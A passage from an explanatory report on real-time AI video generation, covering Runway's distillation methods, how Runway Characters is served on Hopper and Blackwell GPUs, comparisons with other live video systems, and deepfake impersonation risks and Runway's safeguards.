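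*Causal Forcing* trains a causal model by teacher forcing and has the student copy that model instead. Each frame then depends only on its own noise and on earlier frames, so the student has one correct answer to learn. DMD then trains the student on its own output. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that causal teachers are worse, because they compared teachers in the DMD stage, not the copying stage.

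*Context-Matched Distillation* questions the use of a full-attention teacher more generally. It uses a causal teacher instead and reports the best overall results among autoregressive methods on tests of short and long videos. The student also followed changing camera instructions much more closely. A likely reason is that a full-attention teacher assesses each frame using later ones, while a live model has no access to the user's future inputs. If this result holds for large commercial models, Runway's choice of a full-attention teacher may already be outdated.

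A weakness of DMD's reverse KL objective is that it penalizes bad videos more than missing variety. Suppose a teacher makes day scenes and night scenes equally often. A student that makes only day scenes has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. Another student makes both equally often, but one in ten of its videos has a defect that appears in only one in a million of the teacher's. Its divergence is about 1.06, so the objective favors the student that never shows night. *Mask Forcing* (2026) tries to counter this by inserting randomly chosen, cleaner parts of the picture while the student generates its training videos. It reports more realistic results without real video or another training stage.

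On-policy training also doesn't remove every cause of drift. *Trajectory Forcing* (November 2026) cites studies that found colour shifts and blur even in models trained on their own output. Its explanation focuses on the limited information these models use, which is the finished version of each earlier frame without the partly denoised versions that led to it.

### GWM-1

GWM-1, the real-time system that Runway had built on Gen-4.5 by December 2025, consists of three separately trained world models:

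- GWM Worlds turns a still scene into a place that the user can explore. If the user turns around and then back again, the original view should still be there. The prompt can also set rules, for example that a cyclist stays on the ground.
- GWM Robotics predicts what a robot's camera would show after a particular action. Developers can use it to test control software without risking a real robot, or to make extra training data.
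- GWM Avatars animates a character from a single picture and an audio track. Runway later sold it as Runway Characters.

According to *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, GWM-1 can generate up to two minutes of video at 1280 × 720 and 24 frames per second. That is 2,880 visible frames, or 720 latent frames if each one stands for four visible frames, as in Characters. Errors can accumulate over such a long sequence, so Runway must have had some way of controlling them by December.

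Runway probably used an early version of its September method, but hasn't confirmed this. In December it disclosed only that it had trained Gen-4.5 further. The September article connects Runway's real-time research to Characters, which makes one latent frame at a time in four passes. This is consistent with the method.

The September method keeps every latent frame as context, while Characters keeps only the latest six, plus a fixed block of information from the start of the session. This smaller context limits the computation needed for each new frame in a long conversation.

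If Gen-4.5 was the first video model on Rubin, as Runway announced in January, GWM-1 almost certainly ran on older GPUs when it came out. Runway had therefore already got a model based on Gen-4.5 to generate live video before the port, though it hadn't published a time to first frame for GWM-1.

### Did Runway make the March model this way?

Runway hasn't said how it trained the March model, and its September article doesn't mention the demonstration.

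The continuous streaming that PetaPixel reported and the apparent start from a still image are consistent with the September method. The short delay also suggests that the model makes few passes, because 40 passes of a large model would be hard to fit into 100 milliseconds even on a very fast GPU.

These features would also fit several other methods. Runway could have used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated videos from real ones, as APT2 does. It could have trained a causal model without a full-attention teacher, or built the March model from GWM-1, which already generated frames in order. The drift PetaPixel mentioned doesn't help identify the method, since most autoregressive video models drift to some degree.

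The September method fits the GTC demonstration less well in one respect, because its user chooses the caption at the start, while someone at GTC typed new directions as the woman moved. This is a minor objection, since CausVid could already accept a new prompt partway through a video, and Runway could have added the same ability.

The March model was therefore probably an autoregressive model that used few passes. The September method is a plausible way to make one, especially as Runway was working on real-time versions of Gen-4.5 both before and after the demonstration. But Runway published the method six months after the demonstration and may have changed it by then, so the article doesn't prove how the March model worked.

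## How Runway serves a live stream on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

Runway and NVIDIA haven't published a technical account of the March model. The most detailed public account of what live video requires from GPUs is about Runway Characters, the company's talking-character product. Runway launched it on 9 March, a week before GTC (Runway, 2026). In November, Agarwal and colleagues described how they run it on Hopper GPUs and reported further tests on Blackwell.

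Characters is probably not the model Runway showed in March. It already had a name and customers by then, while New Atlas called the March model "as-yet-unnamed", and no public source identifies the two as the same. But Characters shows how much computing a large live video model needs, and how much of its speed comes from software.

### The load of one stream

Characters has about 57 billion weights and makes video at 704 × 1088 pixels and 24 frames per second. It makes one latent frame at a time, in four denoising passes, and the decoder turns each latent frame into four visible frames. Four frames play for 4/24 of a second, so the system has 166.7 milliseconds to make each new set of four throughout the conversation.

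A latent frame consists of 757 tokens. In each pass, the GPUs apply the weights to every token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight:

2 × 57 billion weights × 757 tokens × 4 passes ≈ 345 trillion operations

Agarwal and colleagues give 343 trillion, and the small difference comes from rounding the number of weights. Attention adds about 30 trillion. The total of 373 trillion covers four visible frames, or 93.3 trillion operations per frame. At 24 frames per second, this comes to

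93.3 trillion × 24 = 2.24 petaflops

An H100 is rated at 1.98 petaflops in FP8, the format Characters uses for its large matrix multiplications. One H100 therefore couldn't keep up even at that speed. In practice, the multiplications run at about two-thirds of the rated speed, and the GPU also does other work. The engineers estimate that denoising would take about 230 milliseconds on two H100s, so their design needs at least three.

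Serving several users together, as chatbot companies do, barely helps with Characters, because 757 tokens are already enough to keep the Tensor Cores busy. Adding a second user to the same GPUs would nearly double the time per step, so each user needs a separate set of GPUs.

Runway made Characters by training Gen-4.5 further. Further training usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, so Gen-4.5 may have about 57 billion weights, like Characters. Runway hasn't confirmed this and could have changed the size when it made Characters.

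### How four GPUs share the work

Each Characters session runs on four H100s. Three of them denoise, and the fourth encodes the incoming audio and runs the decoder.

The three denoising GPUs use tensor parallelism. The model has 60 blocks, and each multiplies its input X by a matrix A, does some intermediate work f, including attention, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. Engineers can cut A into three groups of columns and B into three groups of rows, and give each GPU one of each:

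f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂ + f(XA₃)B₃

Each GPU calculates one of the three terms. The GPUs then add the terms and share the sum, an operation called an all-reduce, before starting the next block. With 60 blocks and four passes, each latent frame requires 240 all-reduces.

An alternative is to give each GPU different layers or different denoising passes and send the frames from one GPU to the next. This can produce many frames per second, but each frame has to pass through every GPU before it is finished. StreamDiffusionV2 works this way, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate its delay at 3.2 seconds with four passes on four H100s.

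The decoder needs its own GPU because decoding a latent frame takes 114 milliseconds and denoising it takes 159. A GPU that did both in turn would need 273 milliseconds, well over the limit. Instead, three GPUs denoise one latent frame while the fourth decodes the frame before it and the user watches the one before that. Runway was already using this overlap in May, when denoising took 151 milliseconds and decoding took 119. *The Infrastructure Behind Runway Characters*, an article from the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, describes an earlier arrangement with four GPUs for denoising and separate hardware for the decoder.

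The overlap raises the frame rate but does not reduce each frame's latency, because a frame must still be denoised and then decoded before anyone can see it.

### What the KV cache stores

In an attention layer, every token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query q with the key k of each token it can use, and calculates a weight for token j:

w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

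Here d is the length of a key, and the sum in the denominator covers all available tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values, so a token whose key closely matches the query has more influence on it.

The keys and values of finished frames don't change, so the system stores them in the KV cache and avoids calculating them again. Characters has a separate cache for each of its 60 blocks in each of the four passes, or 240 in total. Each cache holds 5,788 tokens:

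- 1,246 that the system writes once, at the start of the session. They presumably contain information about the user's picture and prompt.
- 4,542 from the six latest latent frames, including the one in progress.

The six frames cover about one second of video, but Amplify Partners reports that Characters can run for more than 40 minutes without a meaningful loss of quality.

Each attention calculation adds 757 tokens to its cache but reads all 5,788. Software that processes cached tokens on every read therefore handles 7.6 times as many tokens as it would if it processed them once, when storing them. The software Runway launched with did several jobs on every read, and these took up 29 percent of the denoising step.

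### Removing the repeated work

The table shows how one denoising GPU spent its time on each latent frame, in milliseconds. The middle column is for the version Runway was using when it ran the tests. The last column is for that version with the combined kernel described in the next part.

| Work | Launch software | After optimisation | With combined kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 84.4 | 85.9 | 54.1 |
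| Multiplication and all-reduce in one kernel | – | – | 40.9 |
| Upkeep of the KV cache | 69.7 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Separate all-reduce | 28.6 | 21.2 | – |
| Converting other values to FP8 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Attention | 13.7 | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| Adjusting the blocks to the noise level | 11.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Other | 11.4 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| **Total** | **239.2** | **153.9** | **138.9** |

Most of the improvement came from three changes to the cache.

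The launch software made room in its cache for each new latent frame by copying all the others one place along. The new software stores the frames in a ring, overwriting the oldest and tracking where the next one goes. It keeps this position on the GPU because Runway uses CUDA graphs, which are recordings of a sequence of kernels that a GPU can replay with little delay. Amplify Partners explains that a recording works only if the data stays at the same memory address and keeps the same size. Runway had therefore already given the cache a fixed size, padding the unused part.

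**Marking positions once.** The model marks each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key. The launch software stored unrotated keys and rotated the whole cache at every read, while the new software rotates each key once and stores the result. The stored keys for recent frames need correcting every 42 steps, when the model lowers its frame numbers by 42 to keep them within a fixed range. The rotation angle for frame number t is ω(at + b), where ω, a and b are constants, so lowering t by 42 always changes the angle by −42ωa. The software can therefore correct all of these keys with the same extra rotation.

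The launch software converted the entire cache to 8-bit numbers (FP8) for every attention calculation. The new software converts each new token once and stores it in FP8. It chooses the conversion scales from the first six latent frames of the session, with a margin of 50 percent for larger values later.

In shorter test runs, these three changes saved 66.7 of the 76.7 milliseconds that the optimised version saved. Runway also stopped recalculating how each block should adjust to the noise level, since every latent frame goes through the same four noise levels. In the main tests, the median time for the denoising step fell from 240.9 to 159.3 milliseconds.

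Better software made the model 1.51 times as fast on the same H100s, with no change to its weights, resolution or number of passes.

### Adding results while the GPUs are still calculating

After these changes, the all-reduce, in which the GPUs add their results together, took more time than anything else except the multiplications. The GPUs began it only after finishing a multiplication. Together, the two operations took 208 microseconds, and they ran 240 times per latent frame.

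Runway first tried using the NVLink switch chips to do the addition. This saved only 0.4 milliseconds per step, because the addition still couldn't start until the whole multiplication had finished. The engineers then extended an open-source kernel that combines the two operations. The kernel divides the output into tiles, and the switches add up each finished tile while the GPUs calculate the next ones.

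The combined kernel takes 154 microseconds, a saving of 54 microseconds each time it runs. It runs 240 times per step, which should save about 13 milliseconds. The measured saving was 11.9 milliseconds, from 159.3 to 147.4. At this speed, the three GPUs reach 42.7 percent of their rated FP8 performance, compared with 26.1 percent for the launch software.

Getting the kernel to work reliably was harder. Two serious bugs escaped every ordinary test and appeared only after PyTorch had compiled the model. One made 96 percent of the output values wrong. Runway fixed both and used the kernel in August, but had to switch it off when servers began running out of memory after an update to PyTorch and NCCL. The kernel was reserving more memory for each new prompt length, and Runway's benchmarks had missed this because they always used the same prompt. Runway switched a corrected version back on in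 October.

### From eight H100s to four

Runway launched Characters on eight H100s per session and later moved it to four B200s, both times without the cache improvements. With those improvements, Characters could run on four H100s, where the optimised software sustains 24.5 frames per second, only 2 percent more than the player requires. The combined kernel raises the rate to 26.4.

The margin is so small that a single slow step can interrupt playback. Every seven seconds, when the frame numbers drop back, one step takes 263 milliseconds instead of 159. In Runway's simulation, this causes no pause if the system can get two steps ahead of the player, but freezes the picture for about 100 milliseconds each time if it can get only one step ahead.

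Records of paying customers' sessions suggest that this usually works. Between 16 August and 4 October, 99.5 percent of sessions lasting at least a second averaged more than 23.5 frames per second. The extra speed from the combined kernel still helped. In each of the five weeks before the kernel returned, 7 to 23 percent of sessions averaged 24 frames per second or less, compared with 0.7 percent in the 15 days afterward.

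When Agarwal and colleagues ran the optimised software on eight H100s, twice as many GPUs as before, the stream was only 1.25 times as fast. Denoising fell to 118.2 milliseconds, but the system still needed 128.7 milliseconds per latent frame because the single decoder GPU couldn't go faster. Adding the combined kernel cut denoising to 98.9 milliseconds but didn't raise the frame rate. A different memory layout for the decoder then cut the time per latent frame to 109 milliseconds.

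In an interview Runway published about presenting Characters at the graphics conference SIGGRAPH, Runway researcher Taras Khakhulin said some things can be optimised only in the method and architecture, but past a certain point the gains have to come from engineering.

### How long the user waits

Agarwal and colleagues measured several delays on the four-H100 system. All but the last are medians.

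| What the clock covers | Delay |
|---|---|
| A piece of audio arriving → its finished video frames | 293 ms |
| The voice agent's first audio → the first speaking frame sent from the server | 493 ms |
| The user finishing a sentence → the character's voice reaching the user | 2.13 s |
| An interruption by the user → the last frame of the old speech leaving the server | 0.78 s |
| A server starting a new session → the first frames | 5.4–9.9 s |

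The 293-millisecond delay depends as much on the schedule as on the GPUs. The fourth GPU waits for the next piece of audio and encodes it before decoding a latent frame, so that the other three GPUs can start on the next latent frame. Each piece of audio lasts 166.7 milliseconds, encoding it takes 9, and decoding the latent frame takes about 117, which adds up to 293.

Faster denoising doesn't change that sum. The combined kernel makes denoising 12 milliseconds faster, but the delay only falls from 293 to 292 milliseconds because the finished latent frame waits longer for the next audio. Unless Runway changed the schedule, a faster GPU would also have to wait for audio, which would keep the delay above 166.7 milliseconds even on Vera Rubin.

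The 493-millisecond delay is longer because speech can begin in the middle of a step. Producing a denoised latent frame takes 289 milliseconds, including the wait for the step already in progress. Decoding takes 117 milliseconds, handing the frames over takes 14, and they spend 74 in the playback buffer. Delivery to the user adds about 190 milliseconds.

Most of the conversational delay comes from the voice agent, an outside company's system that listens to the user and produces the spoken reply. It takes 1.42 of the 2.13 seconds. If the video pipeline took no time, the user would still wait about 1.6 seconds for a reply.

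In May, Runway reported a delay of 1.75 seconds on the server, made up of 1,185 milliseconds for the voice agent and 567 for video. Adding its allowance of 400 milliseconds for the network gives 2.15 seconds, almost the same as the November median. The May figures describe a single session, so they can't show whether the video pipeline became faster. Runway repeated its figure of 37 milliseconds per frame in the summary of a July paper, listed in Runway's *Research Papers*. That is less than a tenth of the 493 milliseconds the pipeline takes to show a response.

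When interrupted, the character takes 0.78 seconds to fall silent because it first finishes the three to five pieces of speech already in the system.

Starting a session is much slower. The server needs about half a second to encode the new picture and prompt and clear the old conversation from the cache. It then makes the first six latent frames without the recorded kernel sequences, because the cache is still filling. These frames take 4.0 to 4.5 seconds in total, or about 700 milliseconds each instead of 159.

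A server takes a median of 6.5 minutes to start, most of which is spent compiling the model and warming it up. Runway therefore has to keep servers running in reserve rather than start one when a customer arrives.

### Effects on picture quality

Storing the cache in FP8 and rearranging calculations can slightly change a model's output. To check whether these changes made the video worse, Agarwal and colleagues generated 53 clips with each version of the software and scored them with SyncNet, a network that measures how well lip movements match speech. The clips included photorealistic people, cartoons, clay figures and non-human characters.

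SyncNet could score 51 of the clips in every version. On its measure of mismatch, where lower is better, the versions' averages ranged from 8.26 to 8.29. Rerunning the same software changed the average by a similar amount, so the test gave no sign that the optimisations had made lip sync worse.

The engineers also ran 10-minute conversations to see whether small errors built up over time. They found no clear decline, but tested only four sessions per version. The results are less certain for stylised characters because SyncNet tracks their faces less reliably.

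Comparing pixels directly would have been misleading. Two runs of the same software produced identical video for the first 21 frames, then diverged because of tiny rounding differences. After ten seconds, they differed as much as runs of different software did. The engineers therefore needed to test something viewers care about, and lip sync is a sensible choice for a talking character. But they didn't ask people to judge the videos, so the tests provide little evidence about subtler changes in skin texture, expression or movement.

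### Two open systems on the same four GPUs

Agarwal and colleagues also ran two systems with public code on four H100s. StreamDiffusionV2 transforms incoming video, and Live Avatar animates a character from speech. Both use models with 14 billion weights, a quarter as many as Characters has.

| System | Resolution | Passes | Frames per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, combined kernel | 704 × 1088 | 4 | 26.8 | 0.29 s |
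| StreamDiffusionV2 | 480 × 832 | 4 | 20.6 | 3.20 s |
| StreamDiffusionV2 | 512 × 512 | 4 | 30.2 | 2.18 s |
| StreamDiffusionV2 | 512 × 512 | 1 | 57.2 | 0.34 s |
| Live Avatar | 384 × 704 | 4 | 21.3 | 1.43 s |
| Live Avatar | 384 × 704 | 3 | 42.3 | 1.13 s |
| Live Avatar | 704 × 1088 | 4 | 6.3 | Not reported |

With four passes, each open system either ran too slowly for live playback or took more than two seconds to respond. Characters ran fast enough for live playback and responded in 0.29 seconds, at the highest resolution in the table.

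The comparison favours Characters in some ways. Runway had tuned its software for this number of GPUs, while Live Avatar's standard setup needs five. The engineers didn't compare picture quality, and they didn't fully verify which StreamDiffusionV2 output frames belonged to which input, so the delays measured for it are less certain. With a single pass, StreamDiffusionV2 responded almost as quickly as Characters and ran at twice the frame rate, though at about a third of the resolution.

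The results also show that a model's number of weights doesn't reliably predict how much computation it needs. At 704 × 1088, Live Avatar needs 166 trillion operations per frame and Characters only 93 trillion, probably because Characters compresses its frames more heavily and so has fewer tokens to process.

### The same model on Blackwell

On NVIDIA's B200, Characters needs three GPUs instead of four. Two denoise and one decodes, and together they take 154.3 milliseconds per latent frame. Switching to the combined kernel and a 16-bit cache reduces this to 142.9 milliseconds. Four B200s take 107.4 milliseconds, and eight take 65.5 if the decoder uses FP8.

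Two B200s did roughly the work of three H100s, so each was about 1.5 times as fast, although a B200's rated FP8 speed is about 2.5 times an H100's. FP8 matrix multiplication alone was 1.9 times as fast. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* has a similar result for Stable Video Diffusion, an older open model that makes short clips. The model takes 15.96 seconds per clip on an H100 and 8.57 on a B200, which is 1.86 times as fast.

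One reason is the FP8 cache, which saves 17.0 milliseconds per step on the H100s but adds 2.4 to 6.7 milliseconds on the B200s. Runway's Blackwell software had no attention kernel that could use the scales stored with the 8-bit cache, so it had to convert the whole cache back to 16 bits before every calculation, which brought back the kind of repeated work Runway had just removed.

Runway also had to rebuild the multiplication part of its combined kernel for Blackwell. The first versions had new problems, including a fault that froze the program while the GPU appeared to be fully busy. The new kernel made the combined operation 1.11 times as fast with two GPUs denoising and 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast with four or more, because there was more communication to overlap with computation.

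The engineers tried using only two B200s, with one of them both denoising and decoding. This took 195.0 milliseconds per latent frame, which was too slow for live video. A similar setup with three B200s took 148.8 milliseconds. The shared GPU reached its power limit of 1,000 watts and lowered its speed, which made its denoising kernels 18 to 26 percent slower. The other GPU then had to wait for it at every all-reduce.

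Two B200s could keep up if the model used 4-bit numbers. They took 141.4 milliseconds with NVFP4 for the matrix multiplications and FP8 for the decoder. But the video differed from the normal output more than ordinary runs differ from each other, and Agarwal and colleagues treat the result only as an indication of the possible speed.

### A rough estimate for one Rubin GPU

Nobody has published a test of Characters on Vera Rubin, so the following is only an estimate. It assumes the same model with the same four passes, still in FP8, on a single Rubin GPU. NVIDIA rates the GPU at 17.5 petaflops in dense FP8, so the denoising time is

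373 trillion operations ÷ (17,500 trillion per second × u)

where u is the utilisation, the fraction of the rated speed that the software achieves. At 100 percent, denoising would take 21 milliseconds. Reading the 57 GB of weights from memory four times would take about 12 milliseconds, so arithmetic would still be the main limit.

No real system reaches 100 percent of its GPUs' rated speed. Characters reaches about 40 percent on the H100. On two B200s, 373 trillion operations in 154.3 milliseconds works out to about 24 percent.

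There is less evidence for Rubin. NVIDIA lists preview results for the language model DeepSeek R1 and for Qwen3-VL, which also processes images, but none for video generation. When throughput mattered more than response time, a Rubin GPU handled about 2.3 times as much work as a GPU in the GB200 rack on both models, although its rating is 3.5 times as high. If Characters also ran 2.3 times as fast on Rubin as on the B200, its utilisation on Rubin would be about 16 percent.

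Decoding takes 117 milliseconds on an H100. Rubin's 16-bit rating is about four times the H100's, so decoding could take 29 milliseconds on Rubin if the software were as efficient there. In the table, the decoder is assumed to lose efficiency in the same proportion as the rest of the model.

| Utilisation on Rubin | Denoising | Decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent, as on the H100 | 53 ms | 29 ms | 82 ms |
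| 24 percent, as on the B200 | 89 ms | 48 ms | 137 ms |
| 16 percent, from the preview results | 133 ms | 72 ms | 206 ms |

One Rubin GPU could therefore plausibly produce a first frame in under 100 milliseconds, but only if the software reaches about a third of the GPU's rated speed. Runway exceeded that fraction on Hopper after a lot of tuning but hadn't reached it on Blackwell by November. Reaching it on Rubin would have been difficult in March, when NVIDIA hadn't yet released its Rubin software to the public.

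The NVL72 has many other GPUs that could share the work. At 24 percent utilisation, using three GPUs for denoising and a fourth for decoding would reduce the total time for both stages to about 78 milliseconds. The same stages take 276 milliseconds on four H100s with the optimised software.

These totals apply only to a session that is already running. They exclude network delay, prompt encoding, any wait for audio, and the slow first six latent frames of a new Characters session. To show the first frame of a new stream in under 100 milliseconds, Runway would have to change how sessions start as well as move to a faster GPU.

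Runway hasn't disclosed the March model's size or number of passes, so it could also have needed much less computation than Characters. Halving the passes would halve the denoising time. At 24 percent utilisation, a two-pass version of Characters would take about 93 milliseconds on one Rubin GPU, compared with 137 for the four-pass version.

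## Live video without Vera Rubin, and who can use it

Models can generate live video without a Vera Rubin rack. In June 2025, nine months before GTC, ByteDance researchers reported a model that generated 24 frames per second on a single H100. By July 2026, other teams were streaming video from gaming graphics cards. The March demonstration still stands out for its short delay. No team behind the earlier systems in the table below reported an HD frame in under 100 milliseconds.

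### Live systems on smaller machines

*Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's APT2 model, which generates each latent frame in a single pass. It streams at 736 × 416 on one H100 and at 1280 × 720 (720p) on eight. An earlier model, MAGI-1, needed 24 H100s to stream at 720p.

World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) followed four months later. It is a model for exploring a scene in a web browser, and it also runs on one H100. Reka's *Real-Time Video Generation* describes a much larger model, with 30 billion weights, that streams at 720p on one H100 server, which usually has eight GPUs. The original model needed more than 100 passes for each segment of video. Reka made it 11.8 times as fast by distilling it to need far fewer passes.

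Two teams ran their models on the RTX 5090, a gaming card that NVIDIA launched in 2025 at $1,999. In *Vidu S1*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report 42 frames per second for a model that animates a character from a picture. They used several cards but don't say how many. *ABot-World-0* (2026) presents a model that runs on a single card and lets a user walk through a generated world with the keyboard.

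The table adds NVIDIA's system from *LongLive-2.0* (2026), which uses the 4-bit NVFP4 format, and a game model from *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026). It also includes Google's world model, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced in *Genie 4*, and Runway's latest world model, described in *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026). A dash means there is no figure to compare.

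| System | Weights (billions) | Resolution | Frames per second | GPUs | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT2 (June 2025) | 8 | 736 × 416 or 1280 × 720 | 24 | One H100 or eight | 0.16 s |
| RTFM (October 2025) | – | – | "Interactive" | One H100 | – |
| Krea Realtime (October 2025) | 14 | About 480p | 11 | One B200 | About 1 s |
| March model (March 2026) | – | "HD" | – | Rack with 72 Rubin GPUs | Under 0.1 s |
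| LongLive-2.0 (May 2026) | 5 | About 480p | – | One B200 | 0.51 s |
| Multiplayer model (July 2026) | 5 | – | 20 | One B200 | – |
| Vidu S1 (July 2026) | – | 960 × 540 | 42 | Several RTX 5090s | – |
| ABot-World-0 (July 2026) | – | 720p | Up to 16 | One RTX 5090 | 1.2 s |
| GWM Worlds 2 (September 2026) | – | 720p | 24 | – | – |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | – | 720p | – | – | – |
| FastFrames, small (November 2026) | 1.3 | 832 × 480 | – | One B200 | 0.04 s |
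| Reka (undated) | 30 | 720p | 24 | One H100 server | – |

The teams measured different things, so the rows can't be read as a ranking. Krea gives about one second for the first frames of a new stream. This fits its other figures, since the model makes 12 visible frames at a time, which takes 1.1 seconds at 11 frames per second. But Chou and colleagues measured 1.68 seconds for the same model on the same type of GPU. They timed it with a full KV cache, and Krea's software recalculates that cache whenever it drops an old frame. A new stream has no old frames to drop, which probably explains much of the gap.

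Resolution also affects how much hardware a model needs. APT2 needed eight times as many GPUs to stream at 720p as at 736 × 416, although a 720p frame has only three times as many pixels. Some of the models also have easier tasks. RTFM shows a scene from new viewpoints, and World Labs lists moving scenes as future work. Vidu S1 animates one character in a fairly steady shot. A model that has to follow any typed direction can't limit its task in these ways.

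### How much a faster design can do on one GPU

Chou and colleagues avoided most of these problems by timing many models themselves, on one B200 at about 480p. The larger FastFrames model and Krea's model both have 14 billion weights and are based on the same open model, Wan2.1. FastFrames responded in 158 milliseconds and Krea's model in 1,675, so FastFrames was 10.6 times as fast on the same chip. By comparison, a Rubin GPU's rated FP8 speed is 3.5 times that of a B200. HunyuanVideo 1.5, which makes whole clips, took 26 minutes to show anything.

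The smaller FastFrames model shows where such gains come from. It uses the same main network as Causal Forcing++, which had a delay of 272 milliseconds. Better software for running that network cut the delay to 196 milliseconds. Chou and colleagues then replaced the decoder with a network that works at low resolution until its last step, cutting the delay to 50 milliseconds. Finally, they trained a small network just to update the KV cache, replacing the extra pass that Causal Forcing++ makes to do this, and the delay fell to 36 milliseconds.

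The new decoder took 1 millisecond instead of 147. But engineers have to train a separate decoder for each model, and the old decoder's video scored higher on a measure designed to predict human preferences. A game developer might accept that loss more readily than a film company.

More powerful hardware would still help with sharper pictures and longer memory. World Labs estimates that a straightforward model streaming 4K video at 60 frames per second would have to produce more than 100,000 tokens per second. To keep an hour of that video in memory, the model would have to attend to well over 100 million tokens, which World Labs considered neither feasible nor affordable in 2025.

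A large rack can also serve more viewers. By Zhang and colleagues' reasoning, if a typical clip gets 100 views and people want as much live video as recorded video, live video would require 100 times as much generation. Nobody knows whether people will want that much live video, but the possibility is one reason a company might buy racks even if one stream needs only a few GPUs.

### What Runway released after March

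Customers can already use Runway Characters, which launched a week before GTC and runs on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Runway offers it through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model on Runway's servers. By May, anyone could also try it in Runway's web app, and Runway named the BBC among the organisations building with it. A website owner can now add a character with one line of code from Runway.

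On 31 August, Runway announced Solaris, a model that generates the screen of an app or website as somebody uses it. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) gives the example of a clothes shop where customers drag a shirt onto a picture of themselves to try it on. Solaris uses each click or drag as input for the next frame, and a separate language model determines what the action should do. For example, the same drag on an X-ray of a hand can zoom in on the wrist or measure the hand.

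In *Solaris*, Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues (2026) say they built the model on Gen-4.5 and aimed for 720p. They don't name the GPUs or give a measured delay, but they write that interactions stop feeling interactive at a delay of around half a second, five times the March figure.

GWM Worlds 2 followed on 3 September as a research preview, and people can ask about it through a contact form. It generates 720p video at 24 frames per second, with sound. The user describes a world and supplies its first frame, then controls the camera and sends short text instructions such as "moves forward" to a character or to the scene. Typing was too slow for live play, so Runway's demo assigns prepared instructions to keys and mouse buttons. Runway doesn't say what hardware the model uses.

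Runway doesn't appear to have released the March model. GWM Worlds 2 resembles it most closely, since both stream HD video and respond to written directions. But Runway describes GWM Worlds 2 as a retrained version of its audio-video model and doesn't mention the GTC demonstration. The March model may have been an early model related to one of these systems, or an experiment that Runway never turned into a product.

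Other companies have moved faster from announcement to release. When Google announced Genie 4 in late October, only selected testers could use it (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Three weeks later, Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*), and the next day it gave developers access through an API (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

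### Does the hardware keep live video from scammers?

March coverage of the demonstration raised the fear that criminals would use live video to impersonate people. PetaPixel described how a scammer could control an AI avatar that reacts to the victim. New Atlas shared the concern but wrote that, because the demonstration ran on a Vera Rubin rack, the technology was within reach of governments and corporations but not yet of "spammers and scammers", though it added that hardware limits seldom last.

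The comfort was justified only for the March model, which nobody outside the two companies could use. Making a live synthetic face doesn't require that model. APT2 could already animate a person from a picture and a sequence of poses in 2025, though most people had no access to it. The Characters API was already open by the time of the demonstration, and its customers don't need their own GPUs. By July, Vidu S1 had a public online demo that accepts uploaded pictures of real people.

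Criminals were also impersonating people on video calls years before this, usually with face-swapping software, a simpler method. The software tracks a real person's face through a webcam and replaces it with someone else's in every frame. The person at the camera supplies the movement and conversation, so the software has much less to generate. Free programs such as DeepFaceLive can do this on a gaming PC.

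Several cases are well documented:

- In 2023, police in Baotou, China, reported that a fraudster had used a face swap to pose as a man's friend on a video call. The man transferred 4.3 million yuan, about $600,000.
- In September 2024, US senator Ben Cardin took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. Cardin ended the call when the questions became suspicious. Senate security officials later warned other offices.
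- In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that took about $46 million. The group used deepfakes to appear as attractive women on video calls.

In the best-known case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million in early 2024 after a video meeting with fake colleagues. The meeting probably didn't involve live generation. Police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance and added fake voices.

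These cases show that live impersonation doesn't need better hardware. They don't show that criminals are using fully generated characters, and for many frauds a face swap is probably good enough. The new risk is automation, because a face swap needs a person at the camera for every call, while a generated character connected to a voice agent could talk to many victims at once. A faster first frame would add little to this risk, because most of the delay in a conversation with Runway's characters comes from the voice agent.

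### Runway's safeguards

In Runway's *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly*, McDowell (2026) wrote that a live avatar is riskier than a recorded deepfake because it can answer questions and overcome objections, and gave the example of a scammer posing as a grandchild.

At launch, Runway banned characters that depict children, and banned depicting public figures or copyrighted material without authorisation. It also banned medical, legal and financial advice. Runway encourages customers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and requires this in some situations. It monitors use, suspends people who break the rules, and lets anyone report a character that uses their face without permission.

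These rules would help most with famous faces, which a filter can recognise. They are weaker against the grandchild scam, because a filter can't detect whether a stranger in an uploaded photograph agreed to its use. McDowell asks what verification Runway should require for real people but doesn't list any among the safeguards. People also can't report a stolen likeness until they find out about it, and the person in the picture usually isn't on the call.

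Live video is harder to moderate than a clip. A company can check a finished clip before showing it, but a live user sees each frame before anyone can detect a problem. McDowell acknowledges this and concludes that safety systems have to predict harm as well as react to it.

McDowell also wrote that few people would believe a character was real, but expected this to change quickly. The claim may have been true of a long conversation in March, but it is less reassuring given that people in Runway's own test of Gen-4.5 identified generated clips only slightly more often than chance.

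Safeguards on Runway's servers don't affect models that people run themselves, such as the one Krea has published. Vidu S1's developers removed harmful videos from their training data, but their paper doesn't discuss consent for the pictures that users upload. Checks by banks and employers, such as calling back on a known number before sending money, work regardless of which program generated the face.

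### Directing and games

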